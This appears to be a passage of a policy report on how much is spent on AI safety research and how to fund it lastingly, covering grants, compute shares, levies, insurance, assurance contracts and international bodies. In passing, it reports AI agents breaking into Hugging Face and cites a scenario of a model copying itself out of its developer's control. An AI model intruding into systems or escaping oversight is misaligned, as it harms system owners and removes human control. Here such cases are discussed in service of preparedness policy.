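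Frontier developers may well spend more than all of these, but they don't publish a safety budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides AI companies' expenses into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no line for safety.

Anthropic's safety spending can still be roughly estimated. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. If the 6% share that Anthropic measured in one week of July 2026 had applied to that $4.1 billion, its safety compute would have cost about $250 million. This estimate excludes salaries, and the company's spending has grown a great deal since. The 6% may also not be typical of the year, and it depends on what Anthropic chose to count as safety work.

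Proposals for what developers should spend are much higher. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI. The following year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure comes from a calculation like Jones's, but both are easier to act on because each is a share of an existing budget.

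### How large the gap is

Gilson puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of that amount. By McAleese's count, the share for 2024 was 0.03%.

Even if governments and developers together spent another $10 billion, the total would still be less than 4% of Jones's 1% of output. Even this comparison overstates the share spent, because it counts money from several countries but the output of only one.

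The size of the gap depends on the estimate of how much should be spent. The funders' money is about 3% of the corrected quick estimate of $56 billion, and another $10 billion would raise the total to about 21%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that spending does little to reduce it would conclude that the world already spends enough.

Most people who have looked at the question don't think that. Gilson quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This seems likely, but the many cheap things nobody has tried are a better argument for it than the 15.8%.

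Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. That is more than 400 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, though Anthropic will spend it over multiple years.

### Could the field use more money now?

Even if $310 billion were the right amount in the long run, it might not be possible to spend it all well next year. One way to judge how much could be spent well is to count the good proposals that go unfunded.

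The largest public test so far is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its partners include government bodies in Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and several charities. New partners later raised the pool to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

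The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 1 in 13. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The 41 shortlisted projects that missed out are better evidence that money was the limit than the low success rate, which could also reflect the institute's screening for relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team. At the average grant, funding those 41 would have cost about £18 million. Funding all 800 applications would have cost about £360 million, including many that the reviewers had good reason to reject.

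Grantmaking.ai, a smaller scheme hosted by Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million.

Good projects do go unfunded, but the visible ones add up to tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, not hundreds of billions. This total may leave out larger projects, because people apply for the funding on offer. A fund with a limit of £1 million per project won't receive applications to build a £200 million laboratory.

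When more money has become available, evaluators have found uses for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed until 2026 by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round. After Moskovitz joined as a second donor, it recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors, planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. Nobody will know for years whether the extra grants were as good as the first ones.

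#### People to give the money away

Funders are short of staff. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, or about $13 million in expected grants per person. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff for an expected $250 million, or $83 million per person. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one person for $40 million.

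Delays are also common. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, promised decisions on two calls for safety research by the summer of 2026 but had announced no winners by November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers admitted that confusion in their own process had delayed decisions and kept some recommended projects from getting money.

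More grant-makers would help, and they cost little compared with the sums they handle. But people who can tell a promising alignment project from a hopeless one could usually do the research themselves, so hiring them as grant-makers takes them away from research.

#### People to spend it

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, published *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for founders of new safety organisations that cites "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". It offers from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand, which suggests that the funder has more money than organisations to give it to.

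Training more researchers takes time, but funders can also attract people from other fields. By November, BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or the prevention of biological threats. The Alignment Project's winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Such researchers already know how to run a project, so they can start quickly.

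Even so, a sudden rise to $310 billion would mostly push up prices, because the supply of experts and chips can't multiply in a year. Doubling or tripling the 2026 total looks manageable, given how quickly grants have grown since 2024. A 167-fold increase could work only if most of the money paid for something other than research staff, such as compute, the physical security of laboratories or compensation for slower development.

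#### Compute and access

Outside researchers need a lot of compute, which is easier to buy than expertise. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing for experiments that most academics could not otherwise run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire first round.

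The institute's staff get priority access to leading models, but a university with a large grant has no right to the same access. An outside team may therefore have plenty of money and still be unable to study the systems that matter most.

The Alignment Project's future is also uncertain. When the institute announced the winners, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. But according to the project's page, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. The project received more than 800 applications, so a lack of interest is very unlikely to be the reason.

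#### Good ideas

Researchers disagree about which work has been worth paying for. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and grants favour low-risk projects, and that the typical AI safety researcher should be much more ambitious. One commenter argues in reply that a well-known ambitious programme, the attempt to work out in detail how models compute their answers, was probably bad for the field because it drew talented people away from more useful work.

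If experienced people can't agree on whether one of the field's largest programmes was a mistake, new funders will find it hard to choose well. Funding several approaches is reasonable when nobody knows which will succeed, but much of the money will achieve nothing, as is usual in early research.

#### Research by AI systems

AI systems may relieve the shortage of researchers, because a funder can rent more AI systems in a day. In one small example, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked all of its output himself. Working this way, he alone has produced at least four linked papers on slowing AI development. With human research assistants, the same work would probably have taken longer and cost more.

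Gan's method still needed an economist who could tell when the algebra was wrong. AI agents can do much more of the work when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a test of whether a safeguard stops a known attack. They help less in deciding which problems matter, or whether a method that works on today's models will work on stronger ones.

AI systems also make proposals easy to write. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind that look AI-generated, according to Manifund. If AI systems produce research faster than experts can judge it, extra funding will produce more papers but not much more safety, and checking the research may be the most useful thing to fund.

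## How could funding be made to last?

A one-year grant can pay for an experiment, but some AI safety work takes five years and some never ends. People are reluctant to leave secure jobs for such work if their salary may stop after a year. Advocates therefore ask for longer-term funding as well as more of it. But if powerful AI is only a few years away, there is also a good case for spending the money now.

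### Work that can't stop and start

A team that investigates accidents has to exist before the accident. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, as Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). One was Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had helped start Redwood and continued to fund it, with a $36 million grant in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this capacity clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

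Training safety researchers and developing theory are both slow. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, and somebody trying to prove that an AI system will behave safely may go years without results. Regulation may not do much to support this work. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate the risk each developer creates and have the government cap that risk, but it acknowledges that this might do too little for long-run safety research because caps mainly reward companies for keeping near-term risk low.

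Benchmarks need money for as long as models keep improving. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument that wears out:

score = quality + bias + noise/B

Here quality is how good the model really is, and bias is any systematic error, such as from training on leaked questions. B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions distinguish between models. If B halves, the random errors in the scores double.

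A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. A question that every model can answer, or that none can, doesn't help rank them. Easy questions therefore stop being useful first. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its release.

Replacing a benchmark's questions gets more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write ones that the best models get wrong. Whoever makes the benchmark also keeps only part of its value. Suppose that spending I on new questions is worth 20√I to society. The best amount to spend is then 100, where one more unit of money brings one more unit of benefit. A company that keeps a quarter of the value would spend only 6.25.

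Esposito and Zhang call for sustained public or quasi-public funding of benchmarks whose organisers keep the live questions secret but publish their procedures. They assume in their model that the cost rises, and their evidence that suitable experts are scarce comes from one platform's data on just over a thousand professionals. AI systems may lower the cost in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but somebody would still have to pay for new questions every year.

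### The case for spending early

Money saved for 2035 cannot help prevent a catastrophe in 2029. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will fully automate software engineering. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to spend quickly, even if that means making some poor grants.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* puts numbers on the benefit of acting early. It uses the same 18-month takeoff as his model of racing developers, but with one regulated developer that doesn't slow its capability research. Customers again give up 11.5% of their services to provide extra compute for safety, but that sacrifice buys different amounts of safety depending on the schedule:

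| Safety research's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 5% throughout (no sacrifice) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from doing more safety research, and the better timing adds nearly seven percentage points.

Safety research reduces danger more when it is done early, because what a developer learns in the first month helps in every later month, and a discovery in the last month protects very little. Early research also takes less service away from customers. Compute and model quality both grow during the takeoff, so a tenth of the developer's compute provides much less service in the first month than in the last.

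In the third schedule, the "early" period of high safety spending lasts for about two thirds of the takeoff. Because total compute doubles every six months, the developer is using four times as much compute for safety at month 12 as at the start. The calculation begins only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so a foundation can't use it to decide how much of its money to spend in 2026, though the argument about early knowledge should apply to foundations too.

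#### What could make waiting better

In the main scenario, safety knowledge never goes out of date. That may be roughly true of mathematical proofs, but benchmarks do go out of date. Early money is therefore best spent on methods that will still work on stronger models, while tests need steadier funding.

Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff. The argument for spending early could reverse if productivity grew more than 3.16-fold, which is quite possible if AI systems take over much of the research. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the takeoff to be much more valuable than time at the beginning, partly because smarter AI systems could help with alignment. A funder who agrees has reason to keep some money back to pay for those systems.

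Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its safety grants. When his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. A foundation that tries to spend everything at once may therefore have to accept much weaker proposals.

#### Committing before anyone knows what works

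Spending early means choosing before the evidence is available. Gan tests how much this matters using 13 possible accounts of how safety research works. In some, the research is less productive. In others, its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and in three it also advances capability. A regulator has to choose one fixed division of compute without knowing which account is true.

In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the regulator's choice leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best fixed choice would. In the other three, where it does, the difference can reach 5.9 percentage points. Customers in those versions get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator assumed, so the regulator could have chosen more safety research.

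This suggests that funders considering a long commitment can set the total before they agree on which methods work. But it doesn't help them choose projects, and the risk can be very high even when the regret is small. If the danger continues after the takeoff, the fixed choice leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, and knowing this in advance would barely have helped.

#### Customers or capability research

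Customers may be the wrong source of compute for safety research. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for the finished AI and for the compute that capability research will free up. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they could use all of the freed compute as soon as the takeoff ends. If they couldn't use any of it, safety research should take compute from capability research too. With a constant safety share, taking from both would lower the risk from 57.7% to 54.8% for the same loss of service.

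Whether to take compute from capability research or from customers also depends on how much of it capability research uses. Gan assumes a share of 50%. Above 64%, taking compute from capability research is cheaper regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64%.

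A funder can make a long commitment and still vary how much it spends each year. With $100 million for five years, it could spend $35 million in the first year, mostly on new methods, and still guarantee a testing team $10 million a year through the fifth year so that the team can hire.

### Donations that depend on AI shares

Much of the money for independent safety work comes from people and foundations with stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna have moved that stake into a non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

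The largest hopes for funding rest on a figure of $40 billion a year in new American giving. Berger was citing a model by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, though the figure is sometimes reported as Coefficient Giving's own projection. Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of what remained each year, they would give $37 billion in the first year and, without investment gains, about $13 billion in the eleventh.

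The estimate covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. AI safety would need about 5% of the first year's money to match what its funders expect to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). At the listing price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

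OpenAI has delayed its IPO. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the target valuation for its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

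A loss of funding caused by falling AI shares would matter less if the shares fell because progress had stalled, since the world might then need less safety research. But they could also fall because of rising interest rates, a price war or a serious accident, and after an accident the need for research would be greatest just as the money ran short. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied many of the field's donors, has already lost a major source of money when a donor's business failed. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes the movement as still recovering from the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

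Money from AI shares can also compromise the people who receive it. A laboratory that investigates a developer may hesitate to publish bad news if its main donor's fortune depends on that developer's share price. Donors can reduce both problems by selling their shares early and putting the money in a fund they don't control.

### Governments change course

Public money depends on elections rather than share prices. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Later that year the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was told to act as the industry's main contact in government. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and concentrated on crime and national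 security, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech.

Both institutes survived, so a change of government doesn't have to destroy a team. But it can change what the team works on, and uncertainty makes people leave. Berger says government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He thinks philanthropy could help by paying for expertise until governments are ready to regulate. Governments could then hire the people trained with that money.

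### Ways to hold a funder to a promise

Lasting funding needs a source of money and something that stops the source from withdrawing.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What binds them | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-year appropriation | Taxpayers | A law | A later legislature cancels it |
| Endowment | A donor | The fund already has the money | Its investments fall, or it pays out too slowly |
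| Levy on developers | Developers and their customers | Tax law | The government spends the money elsewhere |
| Required share of compute | Developers and their customers | Regulation and audits | Companies relabel capability research as safety |
| Joint insurer | Developers, through premiums | A legal duty to insure | Developers take less care once they have cover |
| Assurance contract | Everyone who signs | A contract | One party refuses to sign |
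| Prize | A donor or government | A public promise | Researchers can't afford to work until they win |

#### Appropriations and endowments

Funding is harder to undo if it is set by law rather than by executive order, because a president can revoke an order without Congress but can't repeal a law without it. If a law set aside five years of money, an AI testing team could offer people proper careers. The law should fund the team rather than a particular test, since a test chosen in 2027 may be useless by 2029.

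An endowment is harder to cancel because the donor has already handed over the money, but it pays out slowly. A fund that spends 4% a year needs about $46 billion to provide the $1.85 billion that safety funders expect to give in 2026. The same $46 billion spent evenly over ten years would provide $4.6 billion a year, even without investment gains. If the danger is likely to arrive within ten years, most of an endowment will still be unspent when it does.

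The field's largest donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, are approaching a "spend-down rate", Tuna writes on a page from Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy. At that rate, they would use up their money rather than build a permanent endowment. This suits donors who expect the danger soon. It also makes other donors more important in the long run. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

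Anthropic has proposed something closer to an endowment. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Those shares are worth $75 billion at the listing price, so paying out 4% a year would provide $3 billion annually. But if the share price halved, the payments would too. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations but hasn't said which causes the fund will support, so AI safety may get little or nothing.

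#### A levy or a required share of compute

A levy can pay for work that developers would never fund voluntarily. In the ten-developer example, a programme that costs 300 is worth 10 to each developer and 900 to the public. A levy of 30 on each developer would cover the cost, leaving the developers 200 worse off in total and the public 900 better off.

Jones asks whether a tax on graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise more money as developers bought more chips, which is roughly when the danger would be rising. A levy on developers' revenue would work in much the same way. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 1% levy would raise about $670 million a year from that company alone. The weakness of both is that a finance ministry may spend the money on something other than AI safety.

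The AI Futures Project proposes that developers provide compute directly. In its example, a developer must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits.

Developers could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell the two apart because many projects are both. The proposal would therefore require developers to publish the results and nearly all of the code. A developer that used the safety compute to build stronger models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

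However, developers may keep their best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid leaking them through publication. The research would then be less informative about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers misused all of it. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication. The minimum would rise to 25% only if the scheme was producing safety research without much capability research.

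A required share of compute for safety research grows with a developer's total compute and needs no annual vote. But theorists' salaries and students' fees have to be paid in money, and regulators would need better records of compute use than developers keep now. According to Gan, Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, and its 6% estimate for safety research relied on rough labels.

The think tank IFP proposes making such a shift conditional. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and policy would encourage a developer to move compute and staff to safety research or to serving customers only after it crossed one. Developers would divert no resources if the danger never appeared. This approach suits compute, which a developer can move in a day, much better than doctoral training, which would need to have started years earlier.

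#### Insurers

Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research because it reduces claims. Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual owned by its customers.

The ten-developer example shows why a single insurer might help. Suppose research costing 30 would cut expected claims by 10 at each developer. If each developer had a separate insurer, each insurer would save only 10, so none would pay for the research. A single insurer covering all ten would save 100, and it would have a reason to pay every year for as long as it had claims to prevent.

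The insurer counts only the losses it has to cover, so it would ignore most of the public's 900 unless the law made developers liable for that harm. Being insured can also make developers less careful, and Trout notes that insurers have sometimes failed to prevent this or have charged too little to win customers. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own, since they would still bear the risk themselves.

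#### An assurance contract for ten developers

In an assurance contract, each party agrees to pay a set amount if enough others do. If too few sign, nobody pays. The economists Mark Bagnoli and Bart Lipman analysed the idea in 1989.

Take the programme that costs 30 and benefits each of ten developers by 10. Suppose that the contract asks each for 3 and takes effect only if all ten sign. For any one developer, the possible results are:

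| | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It signs | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| It refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, and it leaves the developer better off if the other nine sign. Without the contract, a developer gained 10 by dropping out while the rest carried on, but under the contract its refusal cancels the programme. The contract also reassures developers that worry about competitors, because they will never pay while their competitors don't.

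The weakness is that a single refusal stops the whole agreement. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of signing, the chance that all ten sign is only about 60%. A developer may also refuse in the hope that the others will pay its share. They might well agree, since nine developers paying 3.33 each would still have a net gain of 6.67 each.

A lower threshold is more robust but brings back free riding. If the contract needs only six signatures, at 5 each, a developer that expects six others to sign does better by staying out. If every developer reasons this way, too few may sign.

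Alexander Tabarrok suggested a variation, the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays people for signing if the contract fails. Suppose the organiser asks each developer for 3.5. If all ten sign, the organiser collects 35, pays 30 for the programme and keeps 5. If anyone refuses, each developer that signed gets 1. A developer gains 6.5 by signing if the others all sign and 1 if they don't, so it should sign whatever it expects the others to do. The organiser takes the risk, losing 9 if only nine sign, so it would need to be at least 64% sure of success to break even.

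Under both contracts, the developers pay for the programme once. To make the funding last, they could put five years of payments into a locked account at the start. If costs and benefits stayed the same each year, each developer would pay in 15 and gain 50. A yearly contract would be cheaper to join, but any developer could end the programme by declining to renew.

Developers still wouldn't by themselves fund a programme that costs 300, but a government could sign as well. If it promised 250 and each developer promised 5, each developer would come out 5 ahead and the public 650 ahead. The government can also make its promise conditional on the developers' promises, which gives them a reason to sign that an unconditional grant would not.

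#### Prizes

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. It works best when anyone can check the result. For example, a funder could plant hidden behaviours in a set of models and pay the first team to find them all without being told the triggers. A prize for a high score on a published safety benchmark would mostly reward training on the benchmark.

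Researchers need an income before they win a prize, so prizes favour teams that already have money. Researchers also have to trust the funder to pay. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison's watch passed its first sea trial in 1762, but he didn't receive the last of his money until 1773, when he was 80.

#### Several funders at once

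A safety organisation can also protect itself by having more than one funder. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing for good in any year. An organisation with one funder has a 59% chance of keeping it for five years. With two funders whose decisions are unrelated, the chance of keeping at least one is 83%.

Funding is more likely to last if it comes from funders who are unlikely to withdraw at the same time. Two donors who both hold Anthropic shares could both withdraw if the share price fell. A donor and a government are a better pair, and adding an insurer or a levy would be better still. Each funder also has to give enough for the organisation to survive on if the others leave. A testing team that needs $10 million a year can't keep going on $2 million from its last remaining funder.

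## Who has to cooperate?

One government can pay for a discovery and let the rest of the world copy it. A limit on dangerous development needs much wider agreement, because one capable developer that ignores it can cause the disaster that the others gave up money to avoid. The parties that have to take part therefore depend on the task:

| Task | Who has to take part | Who can safely stay out |
| --- | --- | --- |
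| Inventing a safety method | One well-funded team | Everybody else |
| Finding flaws in models | Many skilled teams | Any one of them |
| Responding to an accident | The developer, the victims and their governments | Countries the accident doesn't reach |
| Limiting dangerous development | Every developer able to break the limit | Countries with no such developer |

The last task gets harder over time. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so more companies and countries will be able to break the limit.

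### Can one country or company do it alone?

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain more from a collective good than the entire good costs. The developer in the earlier example was such a member, because it gained 40 from a programme costing 30.

The United States would very likely gain enough from safety research to fund it alone. On Jones's figures, removing a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans, so a $10 billion research programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by three in a million. China has about four times as many people and about a sixth of the output per person. If the value of preventing a death scales with output per person, removing the same risk is worth about $23 trillion to China, so it could also justify funding the research alone.

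A leading company can also be such a member, but only for cheaper programmes. Anthropic's owners had $1.5 trillion at stake at the listing price. Cutting the chance of losing it all by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion to them, which could justify a lot of research. The same cut in the risk to Americans' lives is worth more than 2,000 times as much, so the company would stop far short of the spending that is justified for the country.

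A country may not fund AI safety research even if it would gain from doing so. The benefit is spread over 340 million people, while the officials who set the budget face more immediate demands and may doubt that the research will work.

A programme can be less likely to get funded when two countries could each pay for it alone than when only one could. Suppose it costs 30 and is worth 40 to the United States and 40 to China. A country that pays comes out 10 ahead, and a country that lets the other pay comes out 40 ahead. If they can't talk, in one possible equilibrium each pays with a probability of 25%. There is then a 56% chance that neither pays, although either would have paid if it had been the only one able to. If they talk and split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead.

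Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may supply some safety while pursuing their own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that suit them, but warn that uncoordinated moves could intensify the race. They suggest that advanced countries outside any rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though the countries with the strongest AI are currently rivals.

When the collective good is a limit on dangerous AI development, no country can provide all of it alone. Suppose American and Chinese developers each create an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, for a combined chance of 19%. If the United States stops its own developers completely, it still faces a 10% chance and has given up its lead. It can remove the remaining risk only by persuading, paying or pressuring China to stop as well.

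### The bodies that exist

Governments have set up several international bodies and forums for AI safety since 2023, but none of them can stop a company from training or releasing a model. Most test models, collect evidence or give governments a place to talk.

#### Testing

Ten members launched a network of government testing institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

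The network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run at least three joint tests. In October and November 2024, its American, British and Singaporean members ran the same three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, then discussed how these choices affected the results. This matters because governments can't rely on each other's tests if they get different scores for the same model.

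The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the third examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants in the second test, and the network's account of the third lists the same nine. The United States, where several leading developers are based, is missing from both lists.

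The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guide advises on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to show the full extent of its abilities, but developers can ignore it.

#### Evidence

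The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises for governments the research on AI's capabilities and risks. Thirty-three governments backed its 2025 edition, and a second edition followed in 2026.

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

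In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. It adds that AI safety may now concern countries' shared security as well as how companies run themselves.

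The UN's AI panel could respond within months because it reports every year and can publish short briefs in between, though the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce its assessments, and governments must approve its summaries. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the AI panel. Richer countries opposed this. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

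*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research topics from an April 2025 conference attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. The contributors worked at institutions including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people from rival countries and rival companies took part. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. But they contributed as individuals, and the list doesn't commit their employers to fund anything.

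#### Politics

Governments have also held a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025. Safety has become a less prominent theme, as reflected in the change of name from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

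The most important recent agreement is between the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a round of talks on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage includes a limit on development. The channel could still be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was an attack.

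Agreement at the UN is harder to reach. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The draft would confirm that the UN has a role in hosting talks between countries on civilian uses of AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected, but Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The draft also wasn't about limiting dangerous models, so the vote is poor evidence of how many governments would accept such a limit.

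### When prevention fails

Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments might then discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself stronger. The frameworks have no clear trigger or plan for this.

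Mengesha explains the gap by treating preparedness as a collective good. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for an emergency, but the company bears the cost of slowing down, restricting its product or keeping staff on standby. Companies may also prefer to be vague about what would make them stop, since a published trigger weakens their position when they bargain with regulators.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate tipping points in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. An example with invented numbers shows how a known threshold can sustain cooperation. Ten players can each contribute up to 20, and each loses 50 unless the group contributes 150 in total. If everyone contributes 15, nobody wants to contribute less, because holding back even one unit would mean losing 50.

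Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Paying one unit less raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so a player saves 1 and expects to lose 0.5. Everyone has a reason to cut back, although the group as a whole expects to lose 5 for each unit held back.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios, and each company or agency would state in advance what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find that a developer expects a cloud company to shut down a runaway model within an hour, but the cloud company's plan allows a day to confirm the request.

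Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, public compute or government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would forfeit if its own trigger was met and it failed to act.

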